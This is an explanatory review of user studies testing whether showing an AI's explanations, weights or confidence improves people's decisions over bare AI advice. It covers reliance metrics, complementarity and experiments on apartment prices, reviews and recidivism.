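# Black-box versus glass-box AI in user studies: does transparency improve decisions?

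## What the studies compare

People now make many decisions with advice from an AI system. For example, software estimates whether a loan applicant will default, or marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray, and a loan officer or radiologist makes the final decision. Researchers call this assistance black-box if the person sees only the advice. They call it transparent, glass-box or white-box if the advice comes with the model's workings, an explanation or some written reasoning. Dozens of user studies have tested whether transparency improves people's decisions. Their results disagree, partly because they compared transparent assistance with different things.

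### A typical study

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) ran a typical experiment in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant read short descriptions of real individuals. Half the participants saw US census data, such as age, education and occupation, and guessed whether each person had a high income. The other half guessed whether criminal defendants had reoffended within two years. Each participant completed ten practice cases and then fifty that counted, and learned after every answer whether it was right.

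A third of the participants decided alone, a third saw the AI's prediction before answering, and a third saw the prediction plus a short rule. A separate program generated the rule, which listed facts about the individual that were enough to determine the prediction, whatever the other facts were. The researchers compared the groups' shares of correct answers. A coin flip would have scored 50%, and always following the AI would have scored about 84% on the census cases and 69% on the defendant cases.

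### What "transparent" can mean

The rule in that experiment is only one way to show how a model works, and the alternatives differ a good deal in how much they reveal. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that a model may be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is secret and needs more than 130 pieces of information.

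An inherently interpretable model is simple enough to read directly. One of Rudin's examples has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from one Florida county, this model was about as accurate as COMPAS. Another of Rudin's examples is a points score that a judge could add up on paper. Someone released at 22 with two earlier arrests, neither of them for a local ordinance, gets one point for age and one for the arrests, and two points correspond to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years.

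Most modern models don't allow this, so researchers use a second procedure to explain a prediction after the fact. This post-hoc explanation may colour the words or image regions that weighed most in the prediction, show similar past cases, or give the smallest change that would have reversed the outcome ("with $1,000 less debt you would have qualified"). The coloured heatmap is the standard example in medicine (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*). Rudin distrusts post-hoc explanations in general because they only approximate the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%. Heatmaps also don't show what the model does with the region they mark. In one of Rudin's illustrations, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly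 the same on the same photograph of a dog.

A confidence display is a more modest form of transparency, because it warns people which predictions are shaky but gives no reasons. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) told some participants that the model's prediction was "correct N times out of 10" for individuals like the one on the screen. Researchers disagree about whether to treat confidence as part of what is being tested or as part of the baseline. Zhang and colleagues tested it as a feature that might help people judge the advice, whereas Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, also gave it to their comparison group, because most models can supply a confidence figure and explanations should add something beyond it. An explanation that beats a bare prediction might therefore fail to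 beat the comparison group in a study like theirs.

The last form is written reasoning, a few sentences that argue for an answer. Bansal and colleagues used it for law-school admission questions, where highlighting words could not convey a logical contradiction. They found no automated method that produced reasonable explanations, so one of the researchers wrote them with the help of a preparation book. Language models now write such explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) uses some that vary in how persuasive they are meant to be. Written reasoning is easy to read, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. In the law-school experiment it didn't, because a person wrote the arguments and a separate model chose the answers.

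### Why transparency ought to help

The usual argument is that users who can see how a model works can catch its errors. Bansal and colleagues describe the hope that people will accept a piece of advice when its explanation makes sense and be sceptical of it when the explanation doesn't. Zhang and colleagues give a mechanism for explanations that list how much each fact contributed. When the model's confidence is low, perhaps no single fact stands out, and the user infers the low confidence from the explanation.

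Rudin cites researchers who found that their neural network for reading X-rays was picking up the word "portable" on the image, which described the machine, not the patient. Rudin argues that an interpretable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed this at once. Rudin also points out that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. A judge who sees only the score may assume that it covers everything relevant. If the judge could read the model, they would see the omission and could allow for it.

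These examples work because the user can see the flaw and has information the model lacks. If the heatmap for a wrong answer looks just like the heatmap for a right one, the user can't detect the error from it. Even a user who notices that the advice is unreliable gains little without a better answer. The argument is therefore a reason to run the experiments, but it can't replace them.

People also want transparency so they can audit systems for bias, assign responsibility, obtain a patient's informed consent, honour a legal right to an explanation and make scientific discoveries, according to Blackman and Veerapen's review. A system could serve all of these purposes without improving decisions.

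### Three comparisons

Suppose an experiment like the one with census incomes produced these accuracies. The figures are invented.

| Who decides | Correct decisions | Transparent assistance, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People with transparent assistance | 75% | – |
| People alone | 65% | 10 points better |
| People with black-box assistance | 76% | 1 point worse |
| The AI alone | 80% | 5 points worse |

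The human-alone baseline is the score of people working without AI, here 65%. Showing people the AI's advice raised their accuracy to 76%, and adding an explanation lowered it to 75%. A study with no black-box group, which sees the advice without the explanation, could truthfully report that explained advice raised accuracy by ten points, but it could not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. Alufaisan and colleagues note that without a group that saw only the prediction in their own experiment, they would have had every reason to conclude, wrongly, that the explanations improved decisions.

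Only the comparison with black-box assistance isolates transparency, because both groups get the same advice and only one sees how the AI reached it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses this comparison to define the behavioural value of an explanation as the average accuracy of people who have it minus that of people who don't. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), pooled earlier experiments and found an average effect of 0.52 compared with no support, but only 0.09 compared with AI advice without explanations. Both effects are in units of the spread between individual scores.

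The AI-alone baseline is the accuracy that results from following the AI every time. In the table it beats everyone, as it often does in real experiments. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had apparently helped. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with explained AI advice, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. The participants improved a great deal with the advice, but they would have done better still by always following it. There may be legal or ethical reasons to keep a person in charge, but where accuracy is the only concern, a result like this counts against involving one, regardless of whether the explanation helped.

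Team performance is the accuracy of the final decisions a person makes with AI advice. A team achieves complementary performance when this accuracy is higher than both the human-alone and the AI-alone baseline, which in the invented study means above 80%. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call the same result human-AI synergy, and use "human augmentation" for the weaker result of outperforming humans alone.

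Complementary performance is not evidence for transparency either, because it can occur even when an explanation makes decisions worse. If the AI in the table had scored 72% instead of 80%, with everything else unchanged, people with transparent assistance would have beaten both baselines, but the explanation would still have lowered their score by a point. Many experiments can't show whether complementary performance occurred, because the researchers didn't measure the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer synthesis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone that covers generative AI, has an AI-alone score for only 171 of its 1,955 measured effects.

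Some papers count how many people were more accurate than the AI instead of averaging accuracy over the group. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, 14 of the 200 people who had AI advice were more accurate than the AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 24 of the 80 people who saw only the prediction were. This is a looser test than the group average, because over a few dozen cases some people will, by luck, reject the AI's advice when it is wrong.

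### Following advice that is wrong

Overall accuracy can hide an explanation's effect on how people use AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers measure this effect. Overreliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Supporters of explanations hope they will reduce overreliance without increasing underreliance.

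The invented study could include 100 yes-or-no cases, of which the AI gets 80 right. People with black-box assistance follow the good advice 70 times and reject the bad advice 6 times, which makes 76 correct decisions. People with transparent assistance follow the good advice 73 times but reject the bad advice only twice, which makes 75. The totals are almost equal, but the explanation has made people more willing to agree with the AI. Underreliance (rejecting good advice) fell from 10 cases to 7, while overreliance (following bad advice) rose from 14 to 18. If following bad advice is the more dangerous error, this shift matters far more than the one-point difference in the total.

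A participant who agrees with wrong advice may have trusted it, or may have made the same mistake independently. To distinguish the two, many researchers have participants give their own answer before they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis found this step in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Even then, researchers disagree about how to classify a participant who starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong. One common definition counts this as overreliance, while another excludes it because the advice changed nothing.

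### Scoring answers and assigning people

Studies measure accuracy against a reference standard, the set of answers that count as correct. For census incomes, the survey recorded what people earned. Readers can disagree about whether a book or beer review is positive, so Bansal and colleagues kept only unambiguous reviews. In much professional work, the only available standard is the judgement of other experts. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, had eight sleep specialists mark brief disturbances in overnight recordings and scored the results against two different reference standards.

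In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one condition, as in the income experiment. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) found this design in slightly more than 55% of user studies of explanations. Around 30% used a within-subjects design, in which every participant goes through all the conditions, and the rest mixed the two. Within-subjects studies need fewer people, which helps when participants are hard to recruit, as radiologists are. They also compare each person with themselves, so differences in skill between groups can't distort the result.

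When the same people work in both conditions, what they learn in the first can affect how they do in the second. Someone who uses black-box assistance in the morning and transparent assistance in the afternoon may do better in the afternoon just because they have had practice. Practice would then be a confound, something other than transparency that differs between the conditions and could produce the result. Researchers can vary the order across participants to balance this out, but people may retain what they learned from an explanation after it is gone. Haag left such studies out of the meta-analysis for this reason.

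*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a staged comparison in which each participant answers a question alone, then sees the AI's answer, and then sees the explanation. This shows at which stage participants change their minds. But because the explanation always comes after they have considered the AI's answer, it may influence them less than if both appeared together.

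## What an explanation could add in theory

An explanation adds no facts about the case, because software computes it from the case details and the model's prediction. People with black-box assistance usually have both already, so an explanation can improve their decisions only if they would otherwise miss something in that information.

### What an ideal user would gain

Guo, Ustun and Hullman make this precise in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often every combination of case details, prediction and explanation goes with each outcome, and who always picks the action with the best expected result. If R is the highest average score this person can reach with the information in brackets, then

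R(case, prediction, explanation) = R(case, prediction).

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about comparing sources of information. Anyone who has the case and the prediction could in principle work out the explanation, so it gives them no further information about the outcome. By the same reasoning, even the prediction is no use to an ideal user who has all the model's inputs.

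Real people fall short of this ideal, so explanations could help them. A highlight can draw attention to an important sentence that someone skimming a long document might miss. Users seldom know which kinds of cases the model gets wrong, and a strange explanation may be a sign that this is one of them. Working out an answer can also take much longer than checking one, so an explanation that makes checking easy saves effort. The proof also doesn't cover users who can't see all of the model's inputs. A loan officer who gets only a score and a list of reasons may learn something new about the applicant from the reasons.

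The ideal user's score is also an upper limit on what any explanation can achieve. To estimate how much an explanation could add, Guo, Ustun and Hullman calculate what the ideal user could score from the full case and subtract what the same user could score knowing only the decisions people made without explanations. If the difference is small, people already use most of the available information.

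They applied this approach to two earlier experiments. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment on book and beer reviews, the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own decisions didn't already reflect, and seeing them changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, mentioned earlier, heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 points compared with showing only the prediction, and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8.

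### Making an answer cheaper to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. In its main example, the user has to decide whether a maze has a solution, and the AI answers yes or no. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its route, the user can trace it quickly, and only has to solve the mazes where the route runs through a wall. The person and the AI together can then do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person. The route can only confirm a "yes", though, because a faulty route doesn't prove that the maze has no solution.

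Whether an explanation lets users check an AI's answer depends on the task as well as the explanation's format. For example, an AI might highlight text to support its answer. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, users can verify the answer "Ulm" from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source. If the question is whether a film review is positive, the AI may wrongly answer yes and highlight praise for the special effects, which is a plausible reason, even though the reviewer later calls the film terrible. The AI can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, and a user who notices the bad reason may reject the answer. If the question is whether a defendant will reoffend, users can't verify the answer from anything on the screen.

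If this argument is right, Rudin's complaint that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model matters less for a single decision. Fok and Weld would prefer an explanation that lets the user confirm the answer, even if the model never used that reasoning, to an accurate description of the model that doesn't help the user check the answer.

Fok and Weld support their case with 29 comparisons from published studies. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and all five teams outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone. In the other 24, it did not, and 21 of those teams failed to beat both baselines. The remaining three succeeded, but so did people who saw only the AI's advice and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. They also measured complementary performance, meaning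 that the team beats both baselines, which can happen without any benefit from the explanation.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman object that an explanation can be useful without revealing the answer. A doctor who is warned that the model is unreliable still doesn't know from the warning whether a patient is ill, but can rely instead on what they saw when examining the patient. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation sometimes exposes a fatal flaw, like the one in Rudin's X-ray example, but they think such cases are rare. The two groups therefore disagree largely about how often explanations give people usable warnings, which only experiments can answer.

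### How the AI's accuracy can decide the result

Lai and Tan also showed one group the AI's prediction with randomly chosen words highlighted. The highlights contained no information about the review or the model, but this group was 7 points more accurate than people who saw only the prediction, according to the re-analysis by Guo, Ustun and Hullman. The group also accepted the AI's advice more often. The AI was right 87% of the time, so people could improve simply by agreeing with it more.

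A short formula makes it easier to see when this happens. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of right advice that people accept, and r the share of wrong advice despite which they reach the right answer. Then

team accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r.

The first term covers the cases where the AI is right. Someone who rejects correct advice ends up with a wrong answer, so this term counts only the advice people accept. The second term covers the cases where the AI is wrong. With two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one is enough. With more, the person must also find the right one, so r can be lower than the rate at which people reject wrong advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent sum for two-answer tasks.

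Suppose people using a black-box AI accept 90% of its correct advice and reach the right answer in 30% of the cases where its advice is wrong. With a transparent AI, these figures are 96% and 12%. The numbers are invented to illustrate a common worry that explanations make people trust advice more, whether it is right or wrong.

| AI alone | Black-box assistance | Transparent assistance | Effect of transparency |
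|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78.0% | 79.2% | +1.2 points |
| 75% | 75.0% | 75.0% | none |
| 60% | 66.0% | 62.4% | −3.6 points |

With the 80% AI, for example, black-box assistance gives 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.78. Transparency adds 0.06 × p through right advice and subtracts 0.18 × (1 − p) through wrong advice. The two effects cancel when p = 0.18 / (0.06 + 0.18) = 0.75.

People behave the same way in every row. The explanation makes them overrule the AI 60% less often, whether it is right (from 10% of cases to 4%) or wrong (from 30% to 12%). This moves the team's accuracy towards that of the AI alone, so the team improves if the AI was doing better than the team and declines if it was doing worse. A researcher who used the 80% AI would report that transparency helped, although the team still did worse than the AI alone. A researcher who used the 60% AI would report that transparency hurt.

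Experimenters often control the AI's accuracy, because they train the model and select the cases. Within one experiment, both groups get the same AI, so its accuracy is not a confound. Accuracy becomes a confound when readers compare experiments, because an apparent effect of the explanation type may come from the quality of the AI. A single positive result is also hard to interpret because, as Raees and Papangelis point out, people can score higher with an accurate AI merely by complying, without using it any more appropriately.

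In the table, a and r stay the same as p changes, but people adjust how much they rely on an AI. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people rely too much on highly accurate systems and too little on weaker ones. The break-even point from one experiment therefore doesn't apply to another, and researchers need to measure both rates with the AI they mean to study.

An explanation that let people check every answer would help however accurate the AI was. Users would accept all the right advice, so a would be 1, and when the AI was wrong they would do as well as they do alone. Fok and Weld give the example of someone who classifies 80% of images correctly, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If this person can recognise every correct suggestion, the two together classify 82% of images correctly (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80).

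### Telling right advice from wrong

How often people follow an AI is a poor guide to how well they decide. Suppose that an AI is right in two-thirds of cases and a user follows it equally often. The team's accuracy is 100% if the user overrules the AI exactly when it is wrong, but 33.3% if the user overrules it only when it is right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) uses this example to distinguish reliance from accuracy.

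In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned the distinction into a measurement. They compare the better of the human-alone and AI-alone baselines with the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and chooses which answer to follow. The difference is the most that collaboration could add. To explain why real people fall short, they also calculate what the ideal decision-maker would score if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did. The drop in score from this restriction is "reliance loss", which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The remaining shortfall is "discrimination loss", which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

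In the hotel-review experiment, people's own answers added so little that the ideal decision-maker barely beat the AI alone. Even a perfect explanation could hardly have produced complementary performance. The law-school questions used by Bansal and colleagues left much more room for it, because the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People followed the AI somewhat too often, which advice to trust it less would have addressed, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance far more, and explanations didn't significantly reduce either loss.

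These benchmarks probably overstate how well an ideal decision-maker could do. Guo and colleagues calculated them from the experiments' own answers, so the ideal decision-maker is credited with predicting some outcomes that nobody could have predicted. They also ran a more conservative calculation and reached the same conclusions. The method assumes that the final decision is either the person's answer or the AI's, so it doesn't suit tasks such as estimating a price, where people can settle on a figure in between.

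Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, make a similar distinction using signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise. They look at cases where a person's own answer differs from the AI's. H is the share of right advice that people then adopt, and F is the share of wrong advice that they adopt. The standard formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

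where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. The first number, d′, measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and is zero if they adopt both equally often. The second, c, measures their general willingness to take advice. It is positive for people who tend to refuse and negative for people who tend to accept.

Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrests. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases, and then adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take either. In 100 average decisions, the AI correctly contradicted the person 21 times, and the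 person ignored it about 14 of those times. It wrongly contradicted the person 13 times, and the person gave in about 3 of those times. Ignoring good advice therefore led to far more errors than following bad advice, though this count leaves out cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake.

How to improve people's decisions depends on whether they or the AI are more accurate. On the hotel reviews, the AI was far more accurate than people alone, so people would have gained a lot just by accepting more of its advice. On the book reviews, people scored 88% and the AI 84%, so only a better sense of when the AI was right could have helped much. This fits the earlier finding that explanations raised accuracy on the hotel reviews, even when the highlights were random, but barely raised it on the book reviews.

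Four of the ten datasets also had groups that saw explanations or similar aids, 16 in all. Berger and colleagues found no consistent improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, and no consistent change in their willingness to take it. The aids varied across the 16 groups. Some groups saw an explanation without a prediction, and one saw only the AI's overall accuracy.

Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which nobody has to judge advice. A person and the AI answer separately. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they don't, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with answers that people had given without AI. It was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points on average. Compared with the 16 groups with explanations, it was more accurate in 11 cases, about equal in two and less accurate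 in three. The three worse results all came from the hotel reviews, where the tie-breaker did little better than chance.

The procedure works because tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, about twice the rate at which advised people changed their minds. But tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for advised people. The gain outweighed the loss because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. The comparison isn't quite even, since the procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

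### Why people leave good advice unused

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied this reluctance in an online fact-checking experiment. They paid 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with a bonus for accuracy. Each person judged 30 statements and could search the web. Each statement appeared with a probability that it was true, produced by GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely were true. Participants saw no reasons for the probabilities, so the experiment tested a confidence display, not an explanation.

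Participants judged 73.5% of the statements correctly, and the AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Although these averages are similar, the gap between people and the AI varied greatly with the probability the AI gave. When it gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, well above chance. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

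In a second stage with new participants, people who knew only the overall share of true statements scored 68.9%, and people who saw the AI's probability for each statement scored 72.3%. Accuracy rose to 74.9% when the AI decided the cases where its confidence was high and people decided the rest with its probabilities in view. Hiding the probabilities from them made almost no difference (74.7%). In this task, the AI helped mostly on cases where people would have done best to leave the decision to it.

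Agarwal and colleagues found that people ignored a confident AI mainly because they overrated their own judgment, and less because they underrated the AI. Of the statements that participants called certainly false, 29% were true. They estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI would add only 0.1. These estimates assume that all participants combine their own information with the AI's in the same way. People also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%, but this made their own information only slightly worse.

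If the main problem is users' overconfidence in their own judgment, an explanation that makes the AI more credible addresses their view of the AI rather than of themselves. Feedback on their own mistakes might help more, although the experiment didn't compare the two. Professionals may need something else. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Moehring described a separate experiment in which radiologists judged the accuracy of their own readings fairly well but gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its opinion as independent of theirs, although both were based on the same X-ray.

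Agarwal and colleagues later recalculated their results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, with web search. The model was 86.4% accurate on its own, and some of its apparent errors were mistakes in the reference standard. They predict that people who saw its probabilities and made every decision themselves would be 83.0% accurate. The best division of labour would leave 13.9% of the statements to people and reach 86.7% accuracy. These figures assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. If so, even a feature that explained nothing would raise people's accuracy by 3.4 points if it made them follow the AI every time.

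## Online experiments with members of the public

Theory doesn't settle how often seeing a model's workings helps people catch its mistakes. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where researchers can recruit hundreds of people for a short paid task and randomly assign what each person sees.

### Guessing apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran the cleanest of these tests in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They preregistered four experiments (published their hypotheses before collecting the data), with 3,800 people in all. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway.

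Most participants also saw a price predicted by a model, a weighted sum that added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some people saw these weights and others saw only the price. The researchers also varied whether the model used all eight facts or only floor area and bathrooms. They made the two versions give identical rounded predictions for every ordinary apartment in the test. These groups therefore got equally good advice, and only its presentation could explain a difference between them.

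The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of five groups. They practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. Then they saw twelve new ones. For each, people with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual one and gave their own estimate. The table shows the average results for the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve.

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate |
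|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two facts, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight facts, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight facts, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two weights were by far the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. Those who saw eight weights were the worst. But understanding the model didn't lead people to follow it more closely, as the researchers had expected. Those who saw two weights followed their model no more closely than those who had the eight-fact model with its weights hidden.

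Seeing the model's weights did not improve participants' own estimates either. Having a model cut the average error by roughly $100,000. The largest difference between the four groups with a model was $16,000, or about 1% of the average price, and the group that saw eight weights had the largest error. Bansal and colleagues, in their review of earlier studies, report that the model's average error was $200,000, so all four groups would have done better by copying its estimates.

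### Missing a mistake in plain view

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a large error. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced small apartments with many of them. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. People who saw the model's weights had the weight for bathrooms and the odd layout on the same screen, so if transparency helps people catch errors, it should have helped here.

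Seeing the weights instead kept people's estimates closer to the inflated prediction. With the two-fact model, people who saw the weights estimated $1.48 million on average, and people who didn't estimated $1.36 million. With the eight-fact model, the averages were $1.38 million and $1.25 million. For the other unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights were also less accurate than people who didn't, and people without any model were the most accurate.

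New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten to bring them close to typical American ones. The results were nearly the same.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, meaning that the extra detail on the screen drew attention away from the apartment itself. A third experiment, with 1,000 people, gave them a clue. These participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard of any model, and later revised their estimates with the model in view. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the model, a measure called weight of advice:

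weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| / |model's prediction − initial estimate|.

The measure of reliance is 0 for someone who ignores the model, 0.5 for someone who moves halfway to the model's figure and 1 for someone who adopts it. Again, people who saw two weights relied on the model about as much as people who used the eight-fact model with hidden weights. This time, the people who saw the weights did no worse on the unusual apartments. They had already had to look at each apartment on its own, which may be why they noticed the strange layouts.

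Anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they can see, might alone have produced the difference. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. People who knew the weights had correctly guessed that the prediction would be high, while those who didn't had assumed that the model would account for the odd layout and had guessed lower.

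The fourth experiment therefore dropped the guessing step. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave 800 new participants the two-fact model, and half of them saw a message that marked unusual apartments as possible outliers. Without the message, people who saw the weights still priced the three-bathroom apartment higher than people who did not, at $1.43 million compared with $1.32 million. With the message, both groups estimated $1.27 million. The researchers also invented a more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Seeing the weights raised the average estimate from $0.92 million to $1.03 million without the message, but with it the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

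Participants made no initial guess, so anchoring on one can't explain this result. Information overload can, although the message may also have worked by making people trust the model less. The researchers didn't record where people looked or what they were thinking, so they couldn't separate the two explanations. The evidence on catching errors comes from just three apartments, all of which the model overpriced because of their bathrooms. Still, a short warning about the particular case helped people correct the model, while showing them the full model did not.

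### Explanations compared with bare advice

The apartment model was simple enough for people to read directly. For more complex models, researchers have compared people who see only the AI's answer with people who also see a post-hoc explanation.

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reported an early positive result from the hotel-review experiment described earlier. People were more accurate when they saw the AI's prediction along with the words that most influenced it than when they saw the prediction alone. But without the AI's help they did little better than chance, so they had little basis for judging whether a highlighted word was a good reason for the prediction.

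Participants could improve without judging whether the AI's advice was correct, though. The AI was right 87% of the time. Someone who followed it on a random 83% of the reviews and overruled it on the rest would score about 74.4%, almost the same as the 74.6% that participants scored with explained advice. Random highlights also helped, so much of the benefit probably came from participants being more willing to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

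Alufaisan and colleagues found no clear benefit from explaining an AI's predictions in their experiment with census incomes and criminal defendants, which had 50 people in each of six groups. On the census cases, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, people did better with its prediction than alone. Adding a rule that explained the prediction made no clear further difference (p = 0.28, meaning that a useless rule would produce a difference at least this large in 28% of such experiments). On the defendant cases, people scored 63.7% alone and the AI scored 69%, so there was less room for its advice to help. Neither the prediction nor the rule detectably changed their accuracy.

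Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to trust it. The rule didn't measurably improve this sense, and it didn't make participants follow the AI more often overall.

The experiment rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Individual scores among people who judged defendants alone had a standard deviation of 9 points, so a comparison of two groups of 50 could easily miss a true improvement of three or four points.

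It is also unclear how much attention people paid to the rules, since those who saw them took about as long to answer as those who saw only the prediction. When Alufaisan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided, 34 of the 100 people with rules mentioned using the AI, as did 21 of the 100 who saw only predictions. The rules may have made people more aware of the AI without making them better at using it. However, these reports were a poor guide to what people did, since those who mentioned the AI were about as accurate as those who didn't.

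Alufaisan and colleagues suggest that explanations may help only when the material is intuitive. They note that explanations had improved decisions about hotel reviews and food photographs, but not decisions based on tables of facts about loans, incomes or property. Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, which is surely an intuitive task, and found no such benefit.

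### When the AI is no better than the person

Bansal and colleagues wanted a test in which people couldn't do well just by agreeing with the AI, so they chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, while people in pilot studies had scored 87% on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews. On the law-school questions, the AI scored 65% and people in the pilots 67%. In all, 1,626 people took part, with about 100 in each group of the main experiments. Each participant judged 50 reviews or answered 20 questions. For the reviews, the researchers paid a bonus to anyone who scored above 90%, which nobody could do by copying the AI.

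Every group that received AI advice also saw the AI's confidence, and some saw an explanation too. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the advice and its confidence, and 88% when the software also highlighted the words behind its answer. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but the highlights did not improve accuracy further. On the other two tasks, people with AI advice also did better than either alone, by a lot on the law-school questions and slightly on the book reviews, and explanations brought no significant further improvement.

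Poor explanations might have been the problem, because pilot participants had complained about them. The researchers therefore tested highlights that one of them had picked by hand. These were no more effective than the software's, although people liked them. On the beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw the hand-picked highlights called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

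The overall scores combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer led people to accept more of its advice, right or wrong, which made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% where the AI was wrong. People easily recognised most of the AI's mistakes there, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants trusted it less readily after seeing a few. The AI was wrong on only eight reviews in each set and seven law-school questions, and everyone saw the same ones, so a different set of mistakes might have given different results.

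The researchers also tried to reduce overreliance with explanations that changed with the AI's confidence. People always saw reasons for the AI's answer, and when its confidence was low they also saw reasons for the alternative. They agreed with the AI less often in the low-confidence cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

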